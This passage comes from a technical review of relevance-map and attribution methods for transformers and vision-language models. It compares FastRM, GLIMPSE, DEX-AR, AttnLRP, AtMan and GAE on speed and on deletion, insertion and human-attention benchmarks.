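Ben Melech Stan and colleagues timed the original method of computing the maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B on a single A100 GPU. It took around 15 seconds for a 10-token answer and around 14 minutes for a 100-token answer.

Those timings probably reflect the code as much as the method. Ten times as many tokens took 56 times as long, although the sequence grew by only about 90 tokens and each new token should need just one more backward pass. A forward pass of this model over 700 tokens takes about 10 trillion operations, and a backward pass without weight gradients takes about as many. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, a map should take less than a second, but the longer test took more than 8 seconds per token.

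The alternative, FastRM, is a small network trained to predict the maps. It consists of a normalisation layer and one single-head attention layer. Its input is LLaVA's final hidden states, which the model already computes before choosing a token, so FastRM needs neither stored attention maps nor a backward pass. For each image patch, it outputs the probability that the patch is relevant to the current token.

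The training data came from 10,000 questions about photographs. With about 10 tokens per answer, these gave 100,000 pairs of hidden states and GAE maps. More than 90% of the patches in these maps scored less than 5% of the highest score, so Ben Melech Stan and colleagues turned each map into yes-or-no labels, counting a patch as relevant if its score was at least 0.3 times the map's maximum. Of the cut-offs they tried, 0.3 gave the best results in perturbation tests, which remove patches and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

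A separate threshold turns FastRM's probabilities into decisions about which patches are relevant. Accuracy was highest at 0.5, but for the version trained on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the FastRM paper recommends 0.4, on the grounds that marking a few irrelevant patches is better than missing relevant ones.

FastRM took 0.35 seconds for 100 tokens, which is about 2,400 times as fast as GAE, and used 44% less memory on average during generation. A more efficient implementation of GAE would narrow the speed gap considerably.

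How well FastRM reproduces the maps is less clear. At a threshold of 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter version classified 98.1% of patches correctly, but a network that marked no patches would be right more than 90% of the time. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of marked patches that are relevant with the share of relevant patches that are marked. It was only 0.57 for this version, and 0.72 for the version for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Both did better on two other sets of image questions, so they had not merely memorised the training set.

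In the perturbation tests, removing the patches that FastRM ranked highest hurt LLaVA's accuracy more than removing random patches, but less than removing the ones that GAE ranked highest. When the patches ranked least relevant were removed first, FastRM and GAE performed about equally. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues regard FastRM's shortfall as a trade-off of training a small model to imitate a more computationally demanding method.

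Because FastRM imitates GAE, it also learns GAE's errors. It doesn't use the attention that produced a particular answer, so it could produce a typical map for a question on which LLaVA had done something unusual. An average score can hide such failures, yet unusual cases are often the reason for wanting an explanation. FastRM also covers only image patches, and each LLaVA model needed its own trained version. These limits may be acceptable for a live display of which image regions a model is probably using, but GAE's slower computation is the better choice for investigating a single wrong answer.

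Ben Melech Stan and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop. This version adds a confidence measure based on the predicted map's entropy, or how widely the relevance spreads over the image.

### Cheaper methods from 2026

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* also trains a predictor, for models that write long chains of reasoning about an image. The predictor uses attention features to estimate the causal effect of whole regions of the image. This is a better goal than FastRM's because a perfect estimate of these effects would show what the answer depended on. FastRM learns to copy GAE, and even a perfect copy would be only as faithful as GAE itself.

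A method can also need little compute because it ignores the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) adds up fixed word vectors for the prompt, removes one word at a time, and scores each word by how much the sum changes in direction, length and individual dimensions. The resulting scores, called relevance maps in the paper, require no access to a model's attention or gradients. The sum ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give each word the same score. The maps also cannot replace GAE, because the word vectors come from GloVe, a separate and much older resource, and a given prompt would get the same map for every language model, whatever the model answered.

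Two other methods reduce computation by explaining a whole response at once instead of token by token. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced FlashTrace in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* and report that it is over 130 times faster than existing methods on long texts and multi-step reasoning. FlashTrace can also trace importance back through the model's own reasoning, and even one step of this tracing made the attributions more faithful.

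*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the log-probability of a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the words of interest replaced by an end-of-sequence token. One backward pass then divides the difference among those words. For each function, this pass uses the slope of the straight line between the function's values in the two runs, instead of the slope at one point that ordinary backpropagation uses. The contributions of the inputs to each operation therefore add up exactly to the change in its output, and the final scores add up to the measured difference. A word that made the response less likely gets a negative score.

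DeltaTrace rebuilds the attention weights in small blocks and recomputes the other intermediate values one layer at a time, so its extra memory grows linearly with sequence length. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, it took 11.4 seconds and used 18.8 GB, while FlashTrace with a single tracing step took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB.

GAE could not get the same saving by targeting the sum of all the answer's logits, because a link in an early layer might raise one word's logit and lower another's, and the two gradients would partly cancel before the clipping. DeltaTrace's signed scores are meant to combine such effects, but a single total for the response does not show which part of the answer relied on which word. Finding that out requires running the attribution again with a shorter span of the response as the target.

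## Noise in deep models and the weighting schemes that reduce it

GAE can fail badly in a deep decoder. When Shen applied it to Qwen2.5-VL 32B, a vision-language model with 64 decoder layers, the relevance maps agreed with the human heatmaps in VQA-HAT worse than chance. Those heatmaps record where people look when they answer questions about pictures.

Shen measured agreement in two ways. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the 5% of locations where human attention was strongest. An NSS of 1 means the map is one standard deviation above its own average where people looked most. Rank correlation compares how the two maps rank all locations. A random map would score about 0 on both measures.

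GAE over all 64 layers had an NSS of −0.205 and a rank correlation of −0.153. When Shen ran the same update over only the last 12 layers, the NSS rose to 0.591 and the rank correlation to 0.171. Even raw attention, averaged over all layers without gradients, reached an NSS of 0.485, although its rank correlation was only 0.015.

Shen attributes the negative scores to noise that accumulates in the early layers, but random noise alone would only have pulled the scores towards 0. For the scores to fall below 0, the first 52 layers must have given more weight to places that people ignored, perhaps the background patches that act as attention sinks.

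### How small contributions swamp the signal

Clipping could turn random noise into a systematic preference of this kind. Imagine a model with 64 layers of 40 heads each that reads the time from a clock on a wall. The clock's patch contributes 0.01 in each of the last 12 layers and nothing before that. A patch of bare wall has no real effect, but its products of attention and gradient vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every head. Clipping removes the negative half of this variation, which leaves an average of about 0.004 per layer. When the entries of Ā are small, GAE nearly adds up the layers, so the scores are roughly:

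| | All 64 layers | Last 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wall, with clipping | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Wall, without clipping | 0 ± 0.013 | 0 ± 0.005 |

With clipping, the wall receives more relevance than the clock over the full depth, but less over the last 12 layers. Without clipping, the clock receives more in both cases, because the wall's positive and negative products mostly cancel.

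Clipping can change the ranking of patches because it raises scores more where the products are noisier. Each product contains an attention weight, so a patch that attracts heavy attention tends to have larger random products. Early layers probably also have noisier gradients, since more nonlinear layers separate them from the output. Shen did not run GAE without clipping, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from clipping.

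### How GLIMPSE weights heads and layers

Shen's method, GLIMPSE, keeps all the layers but gives most of them very little weight. It starts from the same clipped products as GAE, then combines the heads and layers differently.

GAE averages the heads equally. GLIMPSE first computes a ratio for each head:

ρ = Σ(∇A ⊙ A)⁺ / Σ(∇A)⁺

The ratio ρ is the head's average attention weight, with each link counted in proportion to its positive gradient. If a head has two links with positive gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, and attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1, then ρ is (0.15 + 0.01)/0.4 = 0.4. A softmax over ρ/0.5 turns the ratios into head weights, so this head counts 1.8 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.1. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, no head can count more than 7.4 times as much as another. Heads that concentrate on helpful links get larger weights, but the weights are too even to remove a noisy head's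 contribution.

GLIMPSE then adds up the weighted heads and divides each row by its sum to get a matrix E for the layer. As in the method of Huang and colleagues, this division removes differences in size between rows, so positions that barely affected the answer can gain influence.

To restore differences between layers, GLIMPSE gives each layer ℓ a weight:

αℓ ∝ gℓ × exp(0.2ℓ)

Here gℓ is the total size of the layer's attention gradients. GLIMPSE sums these gradients over the heads before taking absolute values. The layer weights sum to 1. As printed, the formulas for gℓ and ρ include links that the causal mask blocks, so an implementation has to apply the mask again.

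The exponential reflects Shen's assumption that later layers carry more of the meaning. Shen says strong gradients can override it, but in a 64-layer model this is close to impossible for the early layers. The exponential alone makes the last layer's weight about 300,000 times the first layer's and 600 times that of layer 32. To compensate, a layer's gradients would have to be larger than the last layer's by the same factor. If all layers had equally large gradients, the last 12 would hold 91% of the weight. GLIMPSE therefore comes much closer to cutting off the early layers than its use of every layer suggests.

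The printed update, R ← (2I + αE)R, counts the identity twice, which halves the weight of attention relative to it. Because the layer weights sum to 1, all one-step routes to the readout position together have about half the weight of the identity, and all two-step routes together have at most an eighth. A GLIMPSE map is therefore close to a weighted average of the late layers' gradient-weighted attention and includes little of the indirect influence that the matrix product was meant to capture. Doubling the diagonal at every layer would also make it overflow float16 at layer 16, so code that follows the formula needs a number format with a wider range.

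### One map for a whole answer

GLIMPSE repeats these steps for every generated token and averages the tokens' image maps. A token's weight in the average is its probability multiplied by its mean relevance to the words of the prompt. Suppose the answer is "is mustard", and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.99 and "mustard" 0.6. If their mean relevance to the prompt is 0.01 and 0.05, the products are 0.0099 and 0.03, so "mustard" gets 75% of the weight. To make a heatmap over the prompt instead of the image, GLIMPSE weights tokens by their relevance to the image patches rather than to the prompt, again multiplied by their probability.

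Weighting by probability makes the combined map cleaner, but it also gives less weight to the tokens that matter most for finding errors. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed noodles among the dishes in a photograph that contained none. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region that contained nothing like noodles. Because the model assigned the word a low probability, this map had little influence on the combined one. The token's own map is therefore more useful for investigating such an error.

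### What the scores depend on

GLIMPSE reached an NSS of 1.014 and a rank correlation of 0.250, well above both versions of GAE. Shen then removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| Last 20 layers only | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| Equal head weights | 0.950 | 0.234 |
| No gradient sizes in the layer weights | 0.918 | 0.213 |
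| No token weights | 0.780 | 0.182 |
| Last 20 layers only, no depth weights | 0.670 | 0.178 |
| No depth weights | −0.210 | −0.167 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GAE, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |

Without the exponential, GLIMPSE fails about as badly as GAE does over all layers, even with its head weights, gradient sizes and token weights still in place, so none of these protects the map from the early layers. Shen sees the depth weights as both suppressing noise and preserving useful signals from early layers. The evidence that they preserve useful signals is thin, because dropping the first 44 layers lowers NSS by only 0.03, about the size of the uncertainty Shen gives for the full method (±0.032).

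A steeper exponential gives a similar result. With a factor of 1 in place of 0.2, the last three layers would hold 95% of the weight if gradients were equal, and the NSS is still 0.883. Depth weights also matter within the last 20 layers, where removing them lowers the NSS from 0.984 to 0.670 according to Shen's table of results, or to 0.490 according to the text.

Token weights account for much of GLIMPSE's lead over the shortened version of GAE. Shen averaged GAE's maps equally across all the answer's tokens. With the same equal averaging, GLIMPSE's rank correlation is 0.182, hardly better than the 0.171 of GAE over the last 12 layers. Its lead in NSS is clearer, at 0.780 against 0.591. The improvement for explaining a single token is therefore probably smaller than the headline scores suggest. Shen also reports GLIMPSE's best-scoring settings but only two versions of GAE, which might have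 scored better with a different cut-off.

All of these numbers measure plausibility, or how well the maps match what people look at. Shen gives examples in which a map differs from human attention for good reason. When asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered that it was clay. GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the court lines, while people had looked at the player. The model also answered correctly when asked whether a boat's crew was going forward or backward. The map highlighted the oars and the splash, while people had looked at the boat. In both cases, the highlighted regions seem to be better evidence for the answer than what people looked at.

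An earlier study used a different explanation method on VQA-HAT, found a rank correlation of −0.20, and concluded that vision-language models rely on very different regions from those people look at. Shen attributes this result to the method, and may well be right, since GAE and GLIMPSE give opposite signs for the same model. But if researchers choose a method because its maps agree with people, it would be circular to use those maps as evidence that the model relies on the regions people look at.

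### Removing and restoring image patches

Shen's deletion and insertion tests are better evidence of faithfulness because they don't score a map by its resemblance to human attention. Deletion removes the highest-ranked patches from the picture, and insertion restores them to a blurred copy. After each step, Shen measured how likely the model found its own original answer, on a scale where the blurred picture scores 0 and the intact picture scores 1. The results are averages along the curve, up to 5% or 30% of the patches:

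| Ranking | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | 0.975 | 0.901 | −0.089 | 0.133 |
| GAE, all layers | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. GLIMPSE beats every other automatic method, so its gains go beyond looking more sensible. GAE over all layers again does poorly, and removing the patches it ranks highest barely affects the answer. The table has no random ranking, so we can't tell whether GAE did worse than chance on this test too.

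Human attention did best in every column. The people who made those heatmaps knew nothing about Qwen's internals, yet their maps predicted which patches its answers depended on better than GLIMPSE, which uses the model's attention and gradients. Shen treats human attention as an approximation to an ideal explanation. The result also suggests that GLIMPSE still misses some of what the model uses, because an ideal explanation of the model should do at least as well as maps made without knowledge of its internals.

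Shen did not repeat the ablations with deletion and insertion, so the evidence that the depth weights matter so much comes entirely from agreement with people. The weights may improve agreement more than faithfulness.

### What a preference for late layers leaves out

The exponential weighting makes a fixed assumption about where the important processing happens, and research on vision-language models gives reasons to doubt it. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) compared attention maps for the same picture under different prompts. In early and late decoder layers, the model attended to nearly the same few image regions whatever the prompt. In the middle layers, attention moved to a menu board when the prompt asked for the price of an espresso, and to a wall clock when it asked for the time. A method that favours late layers therefore seems to favour the wrong ones. The conflict is not quite direct,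 because *SAGE* examined attention weights, and gradients can pick out helpful links even in a layer that mostly attends to sinks.

Blocking attention provides causal evidence. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention from the question's positions to the image in nine layers at a time and measured how this changed the probability of the correct answer. The question's positions took in visual information in the lower to middle layers, first from the whole image and then mainly from the patches relevant to the question. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports a matching pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On six tasks, information supplied only by the image decayed with depth, and information supplied only by the language side surged in late layers.

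Suppose the word "time" in the prompt receives information about where the clock's hands point in layer 20, and the last position receives that information from "time" in layer 60. The relevance matrix can represent this route, but GLIMPSE gives layer 20 about 1/3,000 of the weight of layer 60 if their gradients are equal. The clock then gets significant credit only if the last position also attends to it directly in a late layer. Models may well do this when they name an object, which would explain why GLIMPSE finds relevant patches in practice. The map would still mostly reflect this later attention to the clock rather than the layer-20 step that extracted the time.

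The best depth also differs between models. According to *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), visual evidence has little effect on LLaVA's emerging answer for about the first 60% of its layers. In PaliGemma, the effect starts early and peaks at layer 14 of 18, and in Qwen2-VL it comes and goes. The factor of 0.2 puts 91% of the weight on the last 12 layers whether the decoder has 64 layers or 32, and those 12 layers make up twice as large a share of the smaller model. Agrawal and colleagues, who reuse GLIMPSE's weights to explain a robot model, chose the factor by a search and got values from 0.3 to 1.3.

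Anyone using GLIMPSE on a new model should therefore check the factor with deletion tests on that model, using examples kept out of the final evaluation. A weight measured from the model itself, like the one Huang and colleagues use to balance attention against the residual connection, would need less tuning, but no one has shown that it solves the problem in a 64-layer decoder.

### Cutting off the early layers

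A simpler remedy is to start the product at a later layer, as Shen did for the second version of GAE. Sengupta and colleagues study how vision-language models count, using a row-normalised variant that also lets the user choose the number of layers, K. They do not report scores comparing it with GAE. They say the heatmaps in their experiments cover all decoder layers, so these experiments are not evidence for the shorter version.

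The sign problem described earlier is more serious, because the printed formula, taken literally, keeps the links that made the answer less likely. One of the study's results depends on whether the code reversed the sign. On pictures with textured backgrounds, prompts that mentioned the objects' colour or shape increased the overlap between the heatmaps and the objects. Sengupta and colleagues take this to mean that such prompts help the models locate the objects. With the printed sign, the same heatmaps would show evidence against the answer. Removing the top-ranked patches would settle the question, since this should lower the answer's probability if the sign is right and tend to raise it if the sign is wrong.

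### Selecting heads by their gradients

Other methods use gradients to choose among heads and have no built-in preference for late layers. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) scores each head by the L1 or L2 norm of its gradients, multiplies the head's attention by its share of the total score, and then runs rollout. A head that strongly opposes the answer gets as much weight as one that strongly supports it, because both norms remove the sign of the gradients.

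GMAR's printed algorithm also differs from rollout in ways that look unintended. It multiplies the layers in the reverse order, and it adds the identity after each multiplication instead of before. Two layers then give

A₁A₂ + αA₂ + αI

where α is the strength of the residual connection. There is no term for a token that moves through attention in layer 1 and through the residual connection in layer 2.

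GMAR still did better than rollout on an image classifier. Its deletion score was 10.62, compared with 12.17 for rollout (lower is better), but its insertion score was only slightly higher, at 12.15 compared with 11.97. Jo and colleagues did not compare GMAR with GAE, and the classifier was an encoder, so GMAR remains untested on the problem that Shen found.

DEX-AR, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, takes each layer's gradients from that layer's own early estimate of the logit, so it doesn't need to multiply layers. It weights each head by how much the head's largest image gradient exceeds its largest text gradient. A head with a maximum of 0.3 for image patches and 0.1 for words gets a weight of 0.2. If the two numbers are reversed, the head gets a weight of zero and drops out, which can't happen with GLIMPSE's head weights.

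Bousselham and colleagues measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much stronger the maps were inside an object's outline than outside it. LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.64 without head weights. Weighting heads by their maximum gradient raised the score to 3.64, but using the average gradient lowered it to 1.09. Averaging over all patches probably dilutes the few strong gradients that point to a small object.

DEX-AR applies the same comparison to whole tokens when it combines their maps. It includes a generated token's map only if the token's largest image gradient exceeds its largest text gradient, and otherwise gives the token a weight of zero. For a picture of a pile of old belongings, the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens. The map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, but the map for "case" was blank, presumably because "suit" had already made the next token obvious.

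To compare methods, Bousselham and colleagues removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. They divided it by the perplexity for the intact picture and took the area under the curve up to 90% of the pixels, so an area of 0.9 means no change on average. They also measured IoU, the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects as a percentage of their combined area:

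| Model | Most relevant first (higher is better): GAE, DEX-AR | Least relevant first (lower is better): GAE, DEX-AR | IoU: GAE, DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.06, 2.31 | 1.03, 0.96 | 21.0, 36.3 |
| BakLLaVA | 11.15, 18.10 | 4.07, 2.48 | 21.1, 35.9 |
| PaliGemma | 1.71, 2.71 | 1.44, 0.90 | 21.1, 23.6 |
| Florence-2 (encoder-decoder) | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.78 | 21.2, 32.5 |

The removal scores are for ImageNet pictures of single objects. DEX-AR scores better in every comparison in the table, and it took 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, while GAE took 6.20. Its scoring advantage nearly disappears on everyday questions about pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, both methods scored 0.93 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, so removing those pixels hardly affected the answer with either ranking.

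GAE's IoU is almost identical in four quite different models. The measure uses the best of 20 cut-offs for each map, including some that mark nearly the whole picture, so even an uninformative map would score about the fraction of the picture that the objects fill. GAE's maps may not have done much better. Its removal scores are better, but raw attention scored slightly higher than GAE on both LLaVA-1.5 (2.17) and BakLLaVA (11.47) when the most relevant pixels were removed first. In these decoders, as in Shen's, gradients and propagation over all layers did not improve on averaging the attention.

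This comparison may not use the original version of GAE. The formula that Bousselham and colleagues give for it clips after summing over heads, which lets supporting and opposing heads cancel. It also sums the heads instead of averaging them, which makes Ā 32 times as large in a layer with 32 heads and gives much more weight to routes with several attention steps. If their code follows this formula, some of GAE's poor results are due to these changes.

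DEX-AR's ablations weaken the case against clipping and early layers. Clipping the gradients raised its IoU on LLaVA-1.5 from 31.6 to 36.3, so clipping need not ruin a map when the method also filters out irrelevant heads. Using all the layers also worked better than using only the last one, which gave an IoU of 33.1. Early layers can evidently help when a method selects heads within them and does not multiply the layers together. However, DEX-AR shows only which image patches mattered, and its head weights exclude any head that responds more strongly to text, even if that head also carried visual evidence.

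## Testing whether the maps identify the inputs a model uses

Both Shen and Bousselham's group checked relevance maps by removing parts of a picture and measuring how the model's answer changed. This is the usual way to measure faithfulness, and GAE's reputation is based largely on such tests, most of which involved encoders.

### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a map ranks four words of a prompt, from most to least relevant, as "umbrella", "left", "walked" and "Maria". A deletion test removes the words one at a time in that order and records the probability of "soaked" after each step. It then starts again with the full prompt and removes them in the opposite order. With invented probabilities:

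| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Least relevant first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The average along a row is the area under the curve. A good ranking makes this area small when the most relevant inputs are removed first, because the probability falls early, and large when the least relevant inputs are removed first. Some papers call these two orders positive and negative perturbation. Papers also differ in whether they track a probability, a logit or the model's accuracy over many examples.

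An insertion test begins with a blank or blurred input and restores the most relevant parts first. Sarpong and Commey say the prediction should rise quickly if the map is faithful. In the example, insertion gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. This is the second row of the table read backwards, so insertion adds no information if it uses the same blank as deletion. It can give a different result if it starts from a different input, such as a blurred photograph.

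Subtracting the first area from the second gives a score, which is 0.28 here. A random ranking scores zero on average, because its reverse is just as random. The subtraction also cancels any effect that depends only on how many words are missing.

### Inputs with holes

The main objection to these tests is that a sentence with missing words, or a photograph with grey squares in it, is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer changes, the cause may be the strangeness of the input rather than the missing information.

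Comparing the map with a random ranking only partly helps, because the map's highest-ranked patches often lie next to each other. Removing them leaves one large hole, while removing random patches leaves many small holes that the model can partly fill in from their surroundings. Retraining the model on damaged inputs would make such holes familiar to it, but the test would then evaluate the retrained model instead of the original.

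In a decoder, deleting a word to test a map also moves every later word to a new position. Replacing the word's vector with zeros keeps the positions but gives the model a vector that stands for no word. Removing the start marker, which acts as an attention sink, may break the model whatever the prompt is. A map that wrongly ranks the marker first could then get an excellent deletion score. A fair test should leave the marker in place for every method.

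### The 2021 tests

To test GAE, Chefer and colleagues drew 10,000 random questions from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. They removed either image regions or question words from the inputs of VisualBERT and LXMERT and measured how often the top answer was still correct. They ran a similar test on ViT, an image classifier, with pictures from ImageNet. In each cell below, the first number is the area when the most relevant parts go first (lower is better), and the second is the area when the least relevant go first (higher is better):

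| Model and input | GAE | 2020 method, with LRP | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, image | 49.90, 68.40 | 49.39, 68.19 | 50.85, 67.68 | 58.41, 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, words | 31.66, 52.79 | 33.91, 49.68 | 36.52, 46.99 | 40.77, 40.93 |
| LXMERT, image | 51.10, 63.24 | 52.75, 61.46 | 54.17, 61.34 | 57.23, 58.64 |
| LXMERT, words | 21.61, 48.70 | 21.68, 48.24 | 32.56, 38.32 | 39.29, 32.05 |
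| ViT | 17.32, 54.61 | 17.03, 54.16 | 23.99, 45.55 | 20.05, 53.10 |

GAE has the best result in eight of the ten comparisons, and its predecessor in the other two. On LXMERT's question words, GAE beats raw attention by more than 10 points in both orders, but on VisualBERT's image regions it wins by less than 1 point. Image tests on these two models can show only small differences between methods, because the models can still answer many questions from the words alone.

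Chefer and colleagues also used relevance maps to outline objects that DETR had detected in 5,000 photographs. GAE had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the 2020 method and 5.6 for raw attention. These scores are low even though an outline needed an overlap of only 0.2 with the true one to count as a match, instead of the usual 0.5, and the results leave out small objects. Under a stricter threshold, the other methods did little better than chance.

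The DETR result supports GAE's cross-attention rules, which the 2020 method lacked. Those rules don't apply to a decoder-only model, which has no cross-attention. The test also measures whether a map covers the object, but a detector may well rely on the background.

None of the four models was decoder-only. VisualBERT, LXMERT and ViT are encoders. DETR has a decoder, but it reads an encoded image through cross-attention and has no causal mask. The 2021 results therefore don't show how well GAE works when a model has attention sinks, a bias towards early tokens, or a readout row that belongs to an ordinary word.

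### Conservative LRP

Lior Wolf, one of GAE's three creators, was soon involved in a rival method, which Ali, Schnake and colleagues presented in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). They returned to LRP and to the requirement that relevance scores add up to the output they explain. Starting from input times gradient, they found two places in a transformer where this requirement fails.

Multiplying the input by the gradient fails to conserve relevance in two places, layer normalisation and attention. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so doubling its input hardly changes its output, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives a total close to zero. The exact share of relevance that remains is ε/(ε + v), where v is the variance of the input and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With v = 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth remains. In attention, the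 problem arises because the weights themselves depend on the input.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass, then compute input times gradient as usual. This requires a few code changes and no relevance matrix. It also means the method assigns a word no relevance for its effect on how much a head attends to other words.

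Ali and colleagues included GAE in their tests on seven text classification datasets and two graph datasets. For text, they started with a sentence of "unknown" markers and restored the words in order of relevance while tracking the probability of the correct class. On IMDB film reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.939 for conservative LRP, 0.872 for GAE, 0.738 for rollout and 0.673 for a random order. Conservative LRP beat GAE on all nine datasets. The largest gap was on handwritten digits represented as graphs, where conservative LRP scored 0.948, GAE 0.426 and a random order 0.324. Ali and colleagues attribute GAE's poor result there to the relevance it assigned to the background.

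Even unmodified input times gradient beat GAE on six of the nine datasets, although it had the highest rate of faithfulness violations when Liu and colleagues tested it on VisualBERT and LXMERT. The order of methods evidently depends on the model and the test, so these rankings may not hold for decoders.

### AttnLRP on language models

AttnLRP, published in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the relevance. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word can therefore receive relevance for affecting the attention weights as well as for supplying content.

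AttnLRP's developers compared it with GAE on decoders. They used Llama 2 7B for two tasks, classifying IMDB reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles after 512 tokens. They replaced the vectors of tokens with zeros in both orders and took the area between the two curves, measured in logits, over 4,000 examples per task. For Mixtral 8x7B, a larger decoder, they used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. They counted how often the token with the highest relevance lay inside the answer:

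| Method | Llama 2, reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Conservative LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | −0.82 | 2.01 | 82% |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |

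GAE does well in this test, coming second on next-word prediction, with 90% of AttnLRP's score, and third on reviews. Rollout does worse than random on both Llama 2 tasks. Using attention and gradients from the last layer alone scores much lower than GAE, so the earlier layers help in this 32-layer decoder. But in Shen's 64-layer vision-language model, including the earlier layers ruined the map.

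Part of AttnLRP's lead may come from its negative scores. When the test removes the least relevant tokens first, AttnLRP can start with those that oppose the answer, and removing them can raise the logit above its starting value. GAE scores opposing tokens about the same as irrelevant ones, so it can't place them first in the removal order.

GAE's maps of the Mixtral passages were also noisier. Their overlap with the labelled answers was 0.40, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP. This overlap mostly measures plausibility, because a faithful map should highlight some text outside the answer. The model has to process the question and rule out other candidates.

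The 2020 method is missing from the table because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests. In the AttnLRP paper's test on Llama 2, the 2020 method's softmax rule made the relevance scores grow to around 10¹⁵, and the heatmap looked like random noise. Dropping LRP made little difference to GAE's scores on encoders, but it may be why GAE works at all on a model like Llama 2. GAE still returned invalid numbers on some Wikipedia examples, which the comparison leaves out.

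Two of GAE's creators, Chefer and Wolf, have since helped to improve AttnLRP in *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that LRP methods ignore the information a transformer uses to represent word order, and it adds rules that assign relevance to each token's position as well as its content. In a test that restored the most relevant tokens first, these rules raised the area under the curve from 0.779 to 0.796 for a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on IMDB. The gain was similar for Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, from 0.365 to 0.377. *Revisiting LRP* calls AttnLRP the state of the art and does not include GAE in its tests of language models.

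### AtMan

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) measures relevance without gradients. It takes one token at a time, multiplies its attention scores by 0.1 in every head and layer before the softmax, and reruns the model. The token's relevance is the resulting rise in the loss on the target. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target, "burgers" gets the highest relevance.

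AtMan needs one forward pass per token but no backward pass, so it uses hardly more memory than ordinary generation. For images, it suppresses similar patches together, because an object usually covers several patches and the model can still recognise it when only one is suppressed.

The multiplication moves every score towards zero, which reduces attention to a token only if its score was positive. A score of −2 becomes −0.2, so its exponential grows from 0.14 to 0.82 before the softmax divides by the total. For tokens with negative scores, the formula as printed therefore measures the effect of increasing attention.

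Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on two decoders, GPT-J for text and MAGMA for pictures. The method they call "Chefer" is the 2020 method that uses LRP, so they did not compare AtMan with GAE. They scored each map by the share of its relevance that fell inside an area that people had labelled. This measures plausibility, and they did not run deletion tests.

On SQuAD passages, AtMan scored 73.7% and the 2020 method 72.7%. On pictures, they scored 65.5% and 58.3%. A completely uniform map would score about 2% on the passages, because the labelled answers take up about 3 of every 153 tokens, and 56% on the pictures, because the labelled objects cover that share of the average picture. The 2020 method was therefore very good at finding answers in text but only slightly better than a uniform map at finding objects in pictures.

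The AttnLRP paper also tested AtMan, with uneven results. On Mixtral, the token AtMan ranked highest was in the answer 86% of the time, and its maps overlapped with the answer more than those of any other method tested (0.83). On Llama 2, it scored only 3.31 for next-word prediction and −0.20 for reviews, far below GAE. Suppressing one token at a time seems to work when a single phrase contains the answer, but it works badly for a review, where many words indicate the same sentiment and the model can do without any one of them.

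### Comparing with leave-one-out

The most direct way to find out whether a token matters is to remove it alone and measure the change in the output:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Leave-one-out scores depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. Computing them takes one extra run of the model per token, so a fast approximation would be useful.

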